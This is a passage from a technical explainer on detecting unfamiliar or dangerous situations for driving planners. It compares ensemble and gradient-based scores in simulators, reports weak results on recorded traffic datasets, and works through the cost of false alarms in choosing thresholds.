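| Ensemble, worst rating | 87% | 88% | 42% |

The planner in the best-rating row serves as a control. It also uses an ensemble but goes by the highest rating any model gives, and it did worse than a single model on roundabouts. So the gain comes from caution when the models disagree, not just from having more models. Even so, the most cautious planner failed on most roundabout runs.

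The variance between the models' ratings also gave useful warning four seconds before a crash, while a single model's log-likelihood did not. In a further version, an expert takes over when the variance exceeds a threshold, and the planner then learns from what the expert does. Success rose with the number of demonstrations, but the paper warns that this version needs many of them and is prone to forgetting what it learned before. The paper sets the threshold by the share of failures the planner may miss, not by how often the planner may interrupt safe driving.

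Later results were less encouraging. On Shifts, scores adapted from this method barely separated new cities from Moscow, and on nuScenes the variance between models had almost no correlation with forecast error. One likely reason for the contrast is that a simulated car about to crash has often already steered into a position no expert would be in. The models' predictions would differ much less on recorded traffic in Tel Aviv, where human drivers are behaving normally.

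### Collision warnings in a simulator

De Vita and colleagues tested their gradient score as a crash warning in Highway, a simpler driving simulator. They trained a planner by reinforcement learning, recorded 10,000 collision-free episodes, and trained a network on these to forecast the last five steps of each past track. They then compared scores from 1,000 safe episodes with scores from 1,000 that ended in a collision, taken one second before impact. The table gives the AUROC.

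| Score | Merging | Intersection | Roundabout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 99.9% | 64.3% | 85.1% |
| Isolation forest (an outlier detector) | 99.1% | 67.9% | 91.1% |
| Gradient score | 99.9% | 96.1% | 95.8% |

These figures are far above the 71% on Shifts, but here the detector has to recognise an imminent crash in a familiar simulator, not an unfamiliar city. One second before impact, the vehicles are usually close together and approaching fast, so a detector that used only the time to collision at current speeds might score nearly as well. De Vita and colleagues didn't include that comparison. Merging was evidently easy, since every method scored above 99%.

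One second is also little time to brake. A car braking at 8 m/s² slows by about 29 km/h in that time, which can make a crash at city speeds less severe but often won't prevent it. Computing the score takes about 3 milliseconds, so nearly all of that second is left for braking.

### The cost of false alarms

Half of the Highway episodes ended in a crash, whereas real driving is almost always uneventful. If the intersection scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold with 1% false alarms would catch 57% of the crashes but, at the simulator's five scores a second, would raise a false alarm every 20 seconds. Reducing that to one every 200 seconds would lower the share of crashes caught to 28%. The real scores may separate better, but De Vita and colleagues report only AUROC.

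How many false alarms a company can accept depends on what the car does in response. Acting on an alarm is worthwhile if the probability that it is correct exceeds

c/(b + c)

where c is the cost of acting on a false alarm and b the benefit of acting on a correct one. Suppose that b is 100. Easing off slightly might cost 1, so it pays when about 1% of alarms are correct. Sudden braking might cost 50, because the car behind may hit it, and then a third of alarms have to be correct.

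In the earlier example where 1% of scenes were shifted, 3.7% of the gradient score's alarms were correct. With these invented numbers, that would justify slowing down a little but not braking hard. Handing control to a human probably also requires more reliable alarms, because a driver who gets 26 needless requests for every useful one will soon stop taking them seriously.
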